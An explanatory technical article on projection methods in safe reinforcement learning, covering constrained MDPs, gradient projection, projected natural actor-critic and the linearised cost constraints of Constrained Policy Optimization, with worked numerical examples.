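# Projection methods in safe reinforcement learning and their cost in neural network weight space

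## Safe sets, constraint functions and what a projection does

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives a state s (for example, a robot's joint angles and speeds), takes an action u and collects a reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward, but this does not rule out behaviour that damages the robot or injures someone nearby. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits, and projection is one way to enforce them. When training would take the agent outside the limits, the algorithm substitutes the closest point inside. The main alternative is to subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward, scaled by a multiplier that is either fixed (a penalty method) or adjusted during training (a Lagrangian method).

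Projection is an old tool in constrained optimisation, and it can be easy to compute for a controller with a few parameters. A neural network has thousands of parameters or far more, and a limit on its behaviour does not translate directly into a limit on their values. Much of the work on projection in safe reinforcement learning is about keeping its benefits without computing it exactly.

### Policies and cost limits

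A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Here the rule is usually a neural network, and its weights θ are the d adjustable numbers inside it. One run of the policy in the real environment or in a simulator is a rollout, and the sequence of states and actions that results is a trajectory. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return,

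J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E stands for the average over all the chance involved. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a complicated robot, so algorithms estimate it from a finite batch of rollouts.

The usual way to add safety is with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the form that most later work on neural networks uses. Each step has a safety cost C as well as a reward. In the paper's experiments, the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The cost return J_C(θ) is the expected discounted sum of these costs, and the task is to maximise J(θ) while keeping J_C(θ) at or below a limit h. There may be several costs, each with its own limit.

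The cost and its limit can be combined into a single constraint function, c(θ) = J_C(θ) − h, which is at most zero when the policy is safe. The safe set is every θ with c(θ) ≤ 0. The violation b is the value of c at the current policy, positive when the policy is over its limit and negative when it is under. Other definitions of safety can be written in the same form. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) collect seven common ones and write each as a function of the policy that must not exceed zero.

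### Safe on average and safe every time

A limit on expected cost still allows individual runs to exceed it. Suppose the limit is an average of one unsafe step per run, without discounting. One policy takes exactly one unsafe step in every run. Another takes none in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 in the remaining run. Both have an expected cost return of 1, so the CMDP accepts both. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) explains that because the constraint averages over starting states and trajectories, even an optimal solution can satisfy it while individual trajectories break the underlying rule. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) sort safety into three levels: guaranteed at all times, satisfied with a stated probability, and encouraged. They put the limit on expected trajectory cost in the lowest level, alongside penalty terms.

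The strict alternative is a state-wise constraint, as in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A function q defines the safe region as the states where q(s) ≤ 0, and this inequality must hold at every time step. Not every rule has this form. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle's average speed over a period of time, which can't be determined from a single state. Wachi and colleagues describe how to convert a limit on a trajectory's total cost into a limit on each step. Their method starts with a budget of h, subtracts each step's cost, and divides the remainder by γ to account for discounting. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within h exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget.

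A constraint on expected cost can also limit the probability of an accident. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers runs of T + 1 steps and a tolerated accident probability δ. An unsafe step has cost 1 − δ/(T+1), and a safe step has cost −δ/(T+1). Over a run, these add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so with γ = 1 the expected sum is at most zero exactly when the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ. However, the constraint rejects some policies that meet the probability limit. For example, with δ = 0.01, consider a policy that is unsafe for all 100 steps of a run, but only in one run out of 1,000. Its accident probability is 0.001, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, which violates the constraint.

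Stricter constraints usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, so the choice of constraint depends on how bad a single violation would be. If a violation means a collision, meeting the constraint on average gives little assurance.

### The nearest safe point

Projecting a point v onto a set replaces v with the point in the set closest to it. If v is already in the set, it stays where it is. The definition requires a choice of distance measure, which is Euclidean (straight-line) distance by default.

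The projection theorem guarantees that every point v has exactly one closest point in any set that is non-empty, closed and convex. A closed set includes its own boundary, and a convex set contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Convexity makes the closest point unique, because if two points tied, the midpoint between them would also belong to the set and would be nearer to v. If the set excludes its boundary, as x + y < 2 does, a point outside it has no closest point in the set, only a sequence of ever nearer ones.

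If a safe set is not convex, a point can have several nearest safe points, and a small change in the point can move its projection a long way. For example, if the safe set is the plane with the inside of the unit circle removed, every point on the circle is equally near the centre. Projection sends (0.01, 0) to (1, 0) and (−0.01, 0) to (−1, 0), so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 2. Projection onto a closed convex set never increases the distance between two points. With a non-convex set, a step-by-step search for the nearest point can also settle on one that is nearest only locally, and a step part of the way from one safe point to another may land somewhere unsafe. The safe weights of a neural network generally form a non-convex set because the network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights.

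The simplest useful convex set is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary: all x with aᵀx ≤ k, where aᵀx is the sum of the products of matching entries and the vector a points straight out of the set. If v lies outside, the shortest way back runs perpendicular to the boundary, so the nearest point is v − ta for some number t. It must sit on the boundary, which requires aᵀv − t‖a‖² = k, where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a. Solving for t, and moving nothing when v is already inside, gives

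P(v) = v − a · max(0, aᵀv − k) / ‖a‖².

For example, to project (3, 1) onto x + y ≤ 2, we set a = (1, 1) and k = 2. The point exceeds the limit by 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and ‖a‖² = 2, so t = 2/2 = 1 and the projection is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).

This formula appears throughout the subject because a smooth constraint function is approximately linear near any given point. Near the current weights θₖ, it is roughly b + aᵀ(θ − θₖ), where the constraint gradient a lists how fast the cost return changes with each weight. Linearising the constraint means requiring this expression to be at most zero, which gives a half-space of weights. Projecting onto that half-space takes arithmetic proportional to d, which is fast even for a large network. Estimating a and b requires rollouts, and the approximation is accurate only near θₖ.

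### Actions, action distributions and weights

A projection can be applied in three places, and a toy policy with one weight shows how they differ. Let the action be u = θs, where the state s ranges from −2 to 2, and call an action safe when it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose training proposes θ = 0.8.

Action projection corrects the policy's output and leaves the weight θ unchanged. In state 2 the policy outputs 1.6, which a filter replaces with 1; in state 1 it outputs 0.8, which is safe and passes unchanged. Weight-space projection corrects θ itself. The safe weights are those between −0.5 and 0.5, so 0.8 becomes 0.5. The policy now needs no filter, but its action in state 1 has also dropped from 0.8 to 0.5, even though 0.8 was safe there, because the same weight determines the action in every state. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026)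 notes the same limitation for full-sized networks, where a shared update need not produce independently chosen output changes in different states.

A third option, between these two, is to project the policy's action distribution. Suppose the toy policy is random, with θs as its average action. One can first find the nearest acceptable distribution in each state separately, ignoring the weights. These distributions have averages of 0.8 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. No single θ gives both averages, so a second step has to fit the network to the targets. If the two states are equally common and the spread of actions is the same in both, the best least-squares fit is θ = 0.56. This gives an average of 1.12 in state 2, so the fitted policy violates the constraint there even though the target satisfied it.

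The literature also calls that second step "projection". *CUP* (2022) compares a method that projects an ideal policy onto the policies a network can represent with one that projects a network policy onto those that satisfy a cost limit. Only the cost limit makes the result safe.

Distance between distributions calls for its own measure, and the usual choice is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The link back to the weights is the Fisher matrix H, a d by d table of numbers. For a small change of weights Δθ, as *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026) derives,

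KL(old policy, new policy) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ.

In the toy example, with normally distributed actions of standard deviation σ, H is a single number, the average of s² divided by σ². If σ is ten times smaller, the same change in θ produces a hundred times the divergence, because the same shift in the average action leaves less overlap between the old and new distributions when they are narrow. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) illustrates this with a picture of two bell curves. In a real network, some weights affect the output much more than others, and H accounts for this difference, unlike Euclidean distance. The approximation is accurate only near the current policy, so algorithms that use it confine each update to a neighbourhood of that policy, called a trust region.

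Measuring distance with H changes which safe point is nearest. The half-space formula becomes

P(v) = v − H⁻¹a · max(0, aᵀv − k) / (aᵀH⁻¹a).

If a change in the second coordinate counts four times as much in the squared distance as an equal change in the first, the projection of (3, 1) onto x + y ≤ 2 is (1.4, 0.6) instead of (2, 0), because the projection now changes the second coordinate less than the first. Computing it requires H⁻¹a, where H is the matrix that defines the distance and a is the constraint's normal vector. For a network with 10,000 weights, H has 100 million entries, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) says that forming the full matrix takes a prohibitive amount of computation in large problems. It instead uses the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that needs only products of H with vectors, so H is never stored.

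### Questions to put to a method

Projection methods differ most in whether they need a formula for the constraint function. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which have a closed form that a computer can check, from implicit ones, which can be checked only after learning a function to do so. A torque limit on a robot's motor is an explicit constraint on the action, but the robot's rate of falling over, as a function of 9,000 network weights, has no usable formula. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) object to action and policy projection because these methods require the designer to know the safe set explicitly and don't certify the underlying weights.

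Even without a formula for the constraint function c, one can sometimes estimate its gradient. Achiam and colleagues do this from sampled trajectories. Cao and colleagues assume only that one can measure c(θ) by running the policy, and that one cannot differentiate it. Projection is far easier when c is linear or convex in the weights, but this is seldom true for a neural network, and Achiam and colleagues criticise an earlier method for assuming linearity.

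Many guarantees work by induction, showing that if one policy is safe, the next is too. They therefore require a safe first policy. Cao and colleagues obtain one by taking a backup controller already certified as safe and adding a network that initially outputs zero. This requirement is much harder to meet without such a controller.

A method may guarantee safety in expectation, at every state, or only on the cases that someone tested, and the guarantee can differ between theory and practice. The stability result of Cao and colleagues covers every state in a certified region, while their practical algorithm checks a chosen validation set of dangerous scenarios. Methods also differ in when the guarantee applies. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that guarantee it only after training has converged, which may be too late for a robot learning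 on real hardware. Their table credits the 2017 method of Achiam and colleagues with neither guarantee, although Achiam and colleagues claim near-satisfaction of the constraints at every iteration. Much of this disagreement arises because the bound behind that claim allows some overshoot, and the algorithm used in practice only approximates the update to which the bound applies.

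## Gradient projection and known safe regions for small controllers, 1960 to 2015

The oldest of these methods, gradient projection, comes from outside reinforcement learning. J. B. Rosen published it in 1960 as a way to optimise a smooth function under linear constraints without leaving the permitted region at any step. Reinforcement learning researchers began using it in the 2000s for policies with few parameters. Projection is easy to compute for policies that small, but finding the boundary of the safe region is harder.

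### Rosen's method

Suppose the current weights θ satisfy every constraint. The constraints that hold with equality make up the active set, and θ lies on their boundaries. The others have some slack, so a small enough step can't violate them. To choose a direction, Rosen's method ignores the slack constraints and finds the direction closest to the reward gradient g that stays on all the active boundaries.

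Let N be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the m active constraints, so that N has d rows and m columns. A direction s stays on the boundaries if Nᵀs = 0. The nearest such direction to g differs from g only by a combination of the constraint gradients, so g − s = Nλ, where λ is a list of m numbers called Lagrange multipliers. Multiplying both sides by Nᵀ makes s vanish and leaves Nᵀg = NᵀNλ. Therefore

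λ = (NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀg,

s = g − Nλ = Pg, where P = I − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀ

and I is the identity matrix.

Murty's *Linear constrained NLP algorithms* describes the rest of the loop. The method moves along Pg until the objective stops improving or the path reaches a new constraint, which then joins the active set. If Pg is zero, the method checks the multipliers. If none is negative, the gradient only points outwards across the active boundaries, and the search ends. A negative multiplier means that moving off that boundary into the safe side would improve the objective, so the method drops the constraint with the most negative multiplier and recomputes P.

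For example, suppose J(x, y) = −(x − 3)² − (y − 1)², which peaks at (3, 1), with the constraint x + y ≤ 2. At (0, 0) no constraint is active, so the method follows the gradient (6, 2) until it reaches the boundary at (1.5, 0.5). There g = (3, 1) and N is the single column (1, 1), which gives λ = 4/2 = 2 and Pg = (3, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (1, −1). The method moves along the boundary in that direction until J stops rising at (2, 0). The gradient there is (2, 2), which gives Pg = 0 and λ = 2, so the method stops.

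The formula for P requires inverting NᵀN, an m by m matrix whose size depends on the number of active constraints, not the number of weights. With three active constraints, it has nine entries however large the network is. P itself is d by d, but an algorithm never has to build it. It can compute Nᵀg, solve m equations for λ and subtract Nλ from g. Murty also gives formulas for updating the inverse when a constraint enters or leaves the active set, which avoids recomputing it from scratch. Engineers apply gradient projection to problems with very many variables, as in *Relaxed gradient projection algorithm for constrained node-based shape optimization*, where the design parameters describe the shape of an object.

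Proving that Rosen's method converges took nearly three decades. *Discussion on the convergence of Rosen's gradient projection method* (1987) proved it for three dimensions, and *Global convergence of Rosen's gradient projection method* (1989) proved it for the general case. Convergence can still be slow. Pattipati (2009), in *Descent Methods for Constrained Minimization, Manifold Sub-optimization Methods, Problems with Simple Constraints*, bounds the fraction of the gap to the optimum that can remain after each step by ((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))², where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the objective along the active boundaries. If κ is 100, the bound is about 0.96, so in the worst case a step removes only about 4% of the remaining gap.

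All of this assumes flat boundaries. If a boundary curves, a step along its tangent can leave the safe set, and the method needs a second movement to bring the point back. Call this the restoration step. Let b now be the list of violations of the active constraints. To first order, a movement r changes them to b + Nᵀr, and the shortest r that brings this to zero is

r = −N(NᵀN)⁻¹b.

The restoration step, which moves the point back toward the safe set, reuses the same small inverse. Suppose the safe set is the unit disc, where c = x² + y² − 1 ≤ 0. A tangent step of 0.1 from (1, 0) lands on (1, 0.1), just outside the disc, where c = 0.01. One restoration step, using the gradient at that point, reduces c to about 0.000025.

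### Constraints estimated from experience

Rosen's method needs the value and gradient of every constraint. Nobody can write these down for a robot that learns by trial and error, but the robot can estimate them from its own behaviour. Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology built a reinforcement learning algorithm on this idea in 2007. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, a 2009 book chapter, is their fullest account of it. The chapter describes an agent with several reward signals. The agent maximises the long-run average of one of them, the intrinsic reward, while keeping the average ρᵢ of each of the others at or above a threshold Gᵢ. In the notation used here, each constraint function is cᵢ(θ) = Gᵢ − ρᵢ(θ). Uchibe and Doya were mainly interested in how different kinds of reward interact, but the same mathematics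 covers safety limits.

Each round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. The agent runs its policy for one episode and records every reward.
2. It estimates each average reward, and the gradient of each average with respect to θ.
3. It puts the constraints that have reached or passed their limits into the active set, and computes P and the restoration step r from their gradients.
4. It updates the weights to θ + α₁Pg + α₂r, where α₁ and α₂ are small learning rates.

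When no constraint is active, P is the identity, r is zero, and the update is an ordinary policy gradient step. Otherwise, Pg runs along the constraint boundaries and r runs perpendicular to them.

An existing algorithm called GPOMDP can do the estimation in step 2. At each time step it computes the change in θ that would make the action just taken more likely, and adds this to a fading sum of earlier changes. Multiplying the sum by a reward and averaging over time gives an estimate of that reward's gradient. The sum doesn't depend on the rewards, so the same sum works for all of them, and adding a constraint requires no extra rollouts. However, the estimates are noisy, and sometimes the estimated constraint gradients are linearly dependent, so NᵀN has no inverse. Uchibe and Doya then use a pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the inverse that exists for every matrix.

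The first test is a problem with three states and three actions. An action has its intended effect with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves the agent at random. The policy is a table of nine parameters, one for each pair of state and action. Three of the four rewards act as constraints with thresholds of zero. The best policy always chooses the first action. Its average intrinsic reward is 1 and its average for each of the three constrained rewards is exactly 0, so the optimum lies on all three constraint boundaries.

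Uchibe and Doya compared their algorithm with two simpler ones over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes. SUM, which maximises the sum of all four rewards, earned the most intrinsic reward but violated a constraint, because a gain in one reward can offset a loss in another. In the second state, for example, the third action yields rewards of 2, 1, −1 and 0, which total 2 even though the −1 counts against a constraint. CONB switches between following the gradient of the intrinsic reward and following that of a constraint. It satisfied the constraints more slowly than gradient projection and failed to maximise the intrinsic reward because it rarely selected that reward's gradient. Gradient projection satisfied the constraints early, varied little between runs after about 1,000 episodes, and found the optimal policy. It has an advantage at an optimum like this one, where a noisy estimate will often show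 some constraint as violated, because the projected update can still use whatever part of the reward gradient runs along the boundary.

The second test is a simulated two-link arm surrounded by four objects. The policy reads two joint angles and outputs two joint velocities, using a weighted combination of 40 basis functions (fixed features of the state). The intrinsic reward depends on the distance to the nearest object, so the arm learns to touch things. One constraint applies to the joint angles. The other applies to a reward that is positive for touching a square, negative for touching a star, and neutral for touching a circle or a triangle. With both thresholds at zero, the arm touched the star early in training and learned to avoid it after about 1,000 episodes. When Uchibe and Doya raised the threshold on the object reward to 0.5, avoiding the star was no longer enough to satisfy the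 constraint. The arm touched the square increasingly often, and its contacts with the other objects fell gradually to zero.

They also ran the method on hardware in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (2008). Three small wheeled robots called Cyber Rodents learned to collect battery packs in a 6 by 5 metre arena while an evolutionary algorithm adjusted their intrinsic rewards. All three were foraging after about 130 minutes. Avoidance took longer to learn than in the group's earlier studies, which the paper attributes to slow policy gradient learning.

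For safety, the early contacts with the star matter more than the final policy. Achiam and colleagues, in the related work section of their 2017 paper, object that the method can't prevent a policy from becoming unsafe. In step 3, a constraint that is not yet active has no influence on the update, however close its boundary is. Rosen's method avoids this problem by calculating how far it can move before it meets the next constraint, but that calculation needs a formula that holds away from the current point. Uchibe and Doya have only estimates at the current policy, so their algorithm can detect that a step has crossed a limit only from the next episode. Recovery is also gradual. In the three-state problem both learning rates are 0.02, so if r is the full correction derived above, each update removes only about 2% of the estimated violation.

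### Natural gradients and the matching projection

An algorithm can avoid overshooting altogether if it is given the safe region in advance, which is realistic for some industrial controllers. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller has three adjustable numbers, called gains, which multiply the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Engineers with a model of the machine can work out which gains keep it stable. *Projected Natural Actor-Critic* (Thomas, Dabney and colleagues, 2013) takes such a region, written Θ, as given and keeps the policy inside it throughout learning. Θ must be closed and convex.

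Thomas and colleagues start from the natural gradient, H⁻¹g, which is the direction of steepest ascent when the Fisher matrix H measures distance. An actor-critic algorithm learns a policy (the actor) and an estimate of how good its actions are (the critic), and a natural actor-critic uses the critic to estimate H⁻¹g. Earlier researchers had proposed projecting such updates back onto a permitted set but had not specified a principled way to do it. Thomas and colleagues derive the projection from mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods that already handles constraints.

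Mirror descent (or ascent, when maximising) chooses a function ψ, maps the current point to the gradient of ψ there, takes the step in that mapped space and then maps the result back. Suppose ψ(θ) = ½θᵀHθ. Its gradient is Hθ, so the first mapping turns θ into Hθ. The step gives Hθ + αg, with α as the step size. Mapping back means multiplying by H⁻¹, and the result is θ + αH⁻¹g, which is exactly the natural gradient update. To add a constraint, mirror descent makes ψ infinite outside Θ. Carrying this through the same algebra produces a natural gradient step followed by a projection: from the proposed point y = θ + αH⁻¹g, move to the point θ′ in Θ that minimises

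(y − θ′)ᵀH(y − θ′).

The distance in this projection uses the same matrix H as the step. Thomas and colleagues show why Euclidean distance can fail by minimising x² + 0.01y² − 0.2x − 0.1y, with x and y non-negative and x + y ≤ 1. The optimum is at about (0.06, 0.94), on the boundary x + y = 1. The downhill direction there is proportional to (1, 1), perpendicular to the boundary and out of the safe set, so an ordinary gradient step followed by Euclidean projection returns to the same point. If H is instead the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01, in proportion to the curvatures, the natural step is proportional to H⁻¹(1, 1) = (1, 100). Euclidean projection subtracts equal amounts from both coordinates, which leaves (−49.5, 49.5), so the algorithm moves away from the optimum until it reaches the corner (0, 1). Projection under H subtracts a multiple of (1, 100), which cancels the step exactly.

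Those two points differ little in value here, but the difference could be larger in other problems. If Θ were only the line segment joining them, the mismatched algorithm would settle at the worst point in the set. Thomas and colleagues prove that with the matching projection, the algorithm always has the same resting points as ordinary projected gradient descent.

Using H adds computation to the projection. Pattipati derives the projected direction for a general distance matrix M, and Rosen's method is the case M = I. The small matrix to invert becomes NᵀM⁻¹N, which is still m by m, but with M = H it requires a computationally intensive product H⁻¹a for each active constraint. When the constraints are linear, Thomas and colleagues compute the projection as a quadratic program, a standard problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. They estimate H as a running average over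 time steps, which requires storing d² numbers, or four for a controller with two gains.

The first experiment by Thomas and colleagues concerns functional electrical stimulation, which moves a paralysed arm by stimulating its muscles. In a detailed simulation, an arm with two joints and six muscles had two seconds to reach a random target. The reward penalised high stimulation and errors in the joint angles. The simulator didn't model shoulder dislocation, so they limited the combined size of certain pairs of gains to restrict the forces on the upper arm bone. They ran three algorithms ten times each, for a million episodes per run. The unconstrained algorithm earned the highest return, but with gains outside the permitted region. Its policy reached the target quickly with low total muscle force, but produced short spikes of force around the shoulder. The algorithm with the matching projection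 came second, and the one with Euclidean projection came last.

In the second experiment, the controller had to keep a crude simulation of the uBot-5, a mobile robot with arms, upright during random movements of its upper body. The controller had two gains, and Thomas and colleagues marked out a conservative region of gain values in which the robot should never fall. Over 100 training episodes, the unconstrained algorithm often left this region and the robot fell, four times in one run. With projection, the robot never fell. Both algorithms ended with gains inside the region, so the constraint mattered only during training, when Uchibe and Doya's method would have given no protection.

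Projection keeps the gains inside Θ at every update, but this guarantees safety only if every controller in Θ is safe, even with the random noise that the policy adds to its actions to explore. The engineer has to establish that. With two gains, an engineer can test a grid of values and plot the result, but nobody can do that for the weights of a neural network.

### Linear constraints shared between tasks

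In *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015) apply projection to an agent that learns many tasks one after another. Each task t has its own policy weights θₜ = Lsₜ, where L is a matrix with k columns shared by all tasks, and sₜ lists how much of each column task t uses. Sharing L lets experience on one task help with the others, but a change to L can also push an old task's policy out of its safe region, so the projection has to respect the constraints of every task seen so far.

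The safe region for each task is defined by linear inequalities, Aₜθₜ ≤ kₜ, where Aₜ and kₜ are given in advance. Linear constraints suit simple controllers because, if the action is a weighted sum of features of the state, a torque limit in a particular state is a linear inequality in the weights.

In each round the agent collects trajectories from one task and updates L and the sₜ by policy gradient, ignoring the constraints. It then projects L and the sₜ to satisfy them. The appropriate distance for this projection, a Bregman divergence, would normally involve the losses from every earlier round, so Bou Ammar and colleagues replace the current loss with a linear approximation, which leaves only a simple quadratic distance. L and sₜ are multiplied together in the constraints, so the algorithm alternates between them. With the sₜ fixed, it solves a semidefinite program, which optimises over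 a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues can't be negative, in this case X = LᵀL. This step is a relaxation that controls the length of each θₜ but drops the information about its direction. The algorithm then fixes L and solves a second-order cone program for the sₜ, which includes the original linear constraints.

Their main theoretical result bounds regret, the total loss over R rounds minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Regret grows at most in proportion to √R, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whereas the regret of earlier lifelong learners grew in proportion to R. The theorem assumes linearised losses and normally distributed actions. Regret measures performance, and the safety of the policies comes entirely from the projection.

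Bou Ammar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on ten versions each of a spring-mass-damper system, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadrotor. On the quadrotor, the method produced weights inside the safe region after observing the task once, compared with 545 observations for a standard policy gradient method and 510 for an earlier lifelong learner. The comparison somewhat favors projection, because an algorithm that projects onto a known region should be inside it after one update, while the other two methods were not given the constraints and entered the region only when their search happened to lead there.

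Achiam and colleagues considered the method unsuited to deep reinforcement learning because the semidefinite program in its inner loop takes too much computation. The program gains a constraint with every new task, and the agent has to solve it again in every round. The size of the network doesn't directly add to this computation, since X is only k by k, where k is the number of shared columns. But the number of weights determines the size of Aₜ, which is d by d, as large as the Fisher matrix, and the algorithm also needs the pseudo-inverse of Aₜ. Researchers used semidefinite programs again in the 2020s, in work on neural controllers.

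Achiam and colleagues also objected that the constraints must be linear, which a faster solver would not change. For example, the policy u = θ₂θ₁s has two weights in sequence. If the state s lies between −2 and 2 and the action u must lie between −1 and 1, the policy is safe when the product θ₁θ₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The weights (0.1, 4) and (4, 0.1) are both safe, with a product of 0.4, but their midpoint, (2.05, 2.05), is unsafe, with a product of about 4.2. The safe set is therefore non-convex even with two layers of one weight each and no nonlinearity between them, so no system of linear inequalities can describe it exactly.

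## Constrained policy optimization and linearised constraints, 2017

Nobody can write down the safe weights of a neural network in advance, so a training method has to locate the boundary of the safe set from rollouts. Lagrangian training did this in the mid-2010s, but it could exceed the constraint limit repeatedly before it converged. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and OpenAI, designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy within or near the limit. Each CPO update replaces the true constraint with a linear approximation and uses it only within a trust region.

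### Multipliers that lag behind violations

Lagrangian training maximises J(θ) − ν(J_C(θ) − h), where the multiplier ν sets how heavily a violation counts against the reward. After each policy update, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier by

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C(θ) − h)),

where α is a learning rate. Researchers also call this a primal-dual method, because it learns the weights (the primal variables) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together.

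If training converges, the final policy satisfies the constraint. Earlier policies may not, because ν rises only after a violation. Suppose ν starts at 0, α is 0.01, and the agent needs ν = 2 to stay within its limit. A policy that exceeds the limit by 10 raises ν by only 0.1 per update, so ν takes 20 updates to reach 2. It then keeps rising until the policy no longer exceeds the limit. By then ν may be too high, in which case the agent gives up reward until ν falls.

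This lag is still a problem. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the resulting oscillation between unsafe behaviour and excessive caution. In its experiments, PPO-Lagrangian, a common method of this type, took an average of about 7 epochs to get back under its limit after a violation on a navigation task and 26 on a simulated running robot, with 20,000 steps per epoch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting.

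Achiam and colleagues found that starting with a large multiplier, ν = 1,000, enforced the constraint on two simple tasks but could greatly reduce the return. Even if the multiplier later falls to a suitable value, it can become too small when the agent learns something new. In one of their experiments, the cost for a four-legged robot trained with a multiplier stayed close to the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked.

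### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

Ideally, each update would choose the policy with the highest return among those that are close to the current policy and have a cost return J_C ≤ h. To check a candidate, the algorithm could run it and measure J_C, but the candidate may be unsafe.

The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. One method weights each trajectory by how much more likely the candidate policy is to produce it than the policy that collected the data. The weight multiplies one factor per action. If the candidate is 5% more likely to take each action in a 500-step trajectory, the weight is 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 billion, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate.

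CPO avoids these products by using the cost advantage A_C(s, u). This is the change in expected future cost if the agent takes action u in state s and follows the current policy afterwards, compared with following the current policy throughout. An exact identity relates it to the cost returns of two policies:

J_C(new) − J_C(old) = E[A_C(s, u)] / (1 − γ).

The average here is over the new policy's actions in the states it visits, with later states weighted less. The algorithm has no data on those states, so CPO uses the states that the old policy visited instead. This gives an approximation, called a surrogate, that the algorithm can compute from existing rollouts with one probability ratio per sample instead of a product of hundreds. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return at the current policy.

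Away from the current policy, the surrogate is wrong to the extent that the two policies visit different states. Achiam and colleagues bound this error. Let D be the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), averaged over the states the old policy visits. They prove that the state distributions differ by at most 2γD/(1 − γ), again as a sum of absolute differences. Let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Then

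J_C(new) ≤ J_C(old) + E[A_C(s, u)] / (1 − γ) + 2γεD / (1 − γ)²,

where the average now uses the old policy's states. A matching lower bound holds for the reward.

Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest difference between the policies in any state, but practical trust region algorithms limit the average KL divergence. The new bound works with those algorithms because Pinsker's inequality implies that D is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence.

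An update that kept the whole right-hand side below h would guarantee that a safe policy is followed by another safe policy. But the last term is so large when γ is close to 1 that the steps would be tiny. CPO therefore leaves it out and limits the average KL divergence to a fixed value δ. Its update maximises the average reward advantage subject to

J_C(old) + E[A_C(s, u)] / (1 − γ) ≤ h and KL ≤ δ.

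### How loose the guarantee is

The omitted term reappears as a limit on how far the new policy can exceed its constraint:

J_C(new) ≤ h + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)².

Achiam and colleagues used a trust region size of δ = 0.01 in their experiments. With γ = 0.99, √(2δ) is about 0.14 and γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so the bound allows an overshoot of about 1,400ε. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1 and a safe step has a cost of 0, the maximum cost return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, for a policy that is unsafe at every step. With ε = 1, the allowed overshoot is 14 times that maximum, so the bound rules out no policy. Guaranteeing an overshoot of at most 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller than the value they used.

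In practice ε may be well below 1. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so a policy that barely differs from it has an average advantage near zero too. However, ε depends on the worst state, and the trust region limits only the average change across states, so a large change of behaviour in one rarely visited state can keep ε high.

The overshoot doesn't accumulate across updates. CPO measures the current cost return again before each update, so the same form of bound applies after any number of them. However, the proof assumes that the algorithm solves the surrogate problem exactly, which the practical version does not do.

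### One update in practice

Solving the surrogate problem directly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO approximates it near the current weights. It linearises the reward and cost surrogates and uses the Fisher matrix H for the KL divergence. The weight change Δθ then solves

maximise gᵀΔθ subject to b + aᵀΔθ ≤ 0 and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

The first constraint is a half-space and the second is an ellipsoid around the current weights. This is a convex problem in d variables, but its dual has only one variable for the trust region, λ, and one for each cost limit. With three cost limits, the algorithm searches over four numbers however large the network is. For a single limit with multiplier ν, the solution has the form

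Δθ = H⁻¹(g − νa) / λ.

CPO computes λ and ν from scratch at every update, so ν doesn't lag behind the violation as it does in Lagrangian training. With one constraint, a formula gives both values directly.

The connection with projection is clearest when the cost limit restricts the step. Write q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹a and s = aᵀH⁻¹a. The solution then splits into two movements:

Δθ = −(b/s)H⁻¹a + tH⁻¹(g − (r/s)a), where t = √((2δ − b²/s) / (q − r²/s)).

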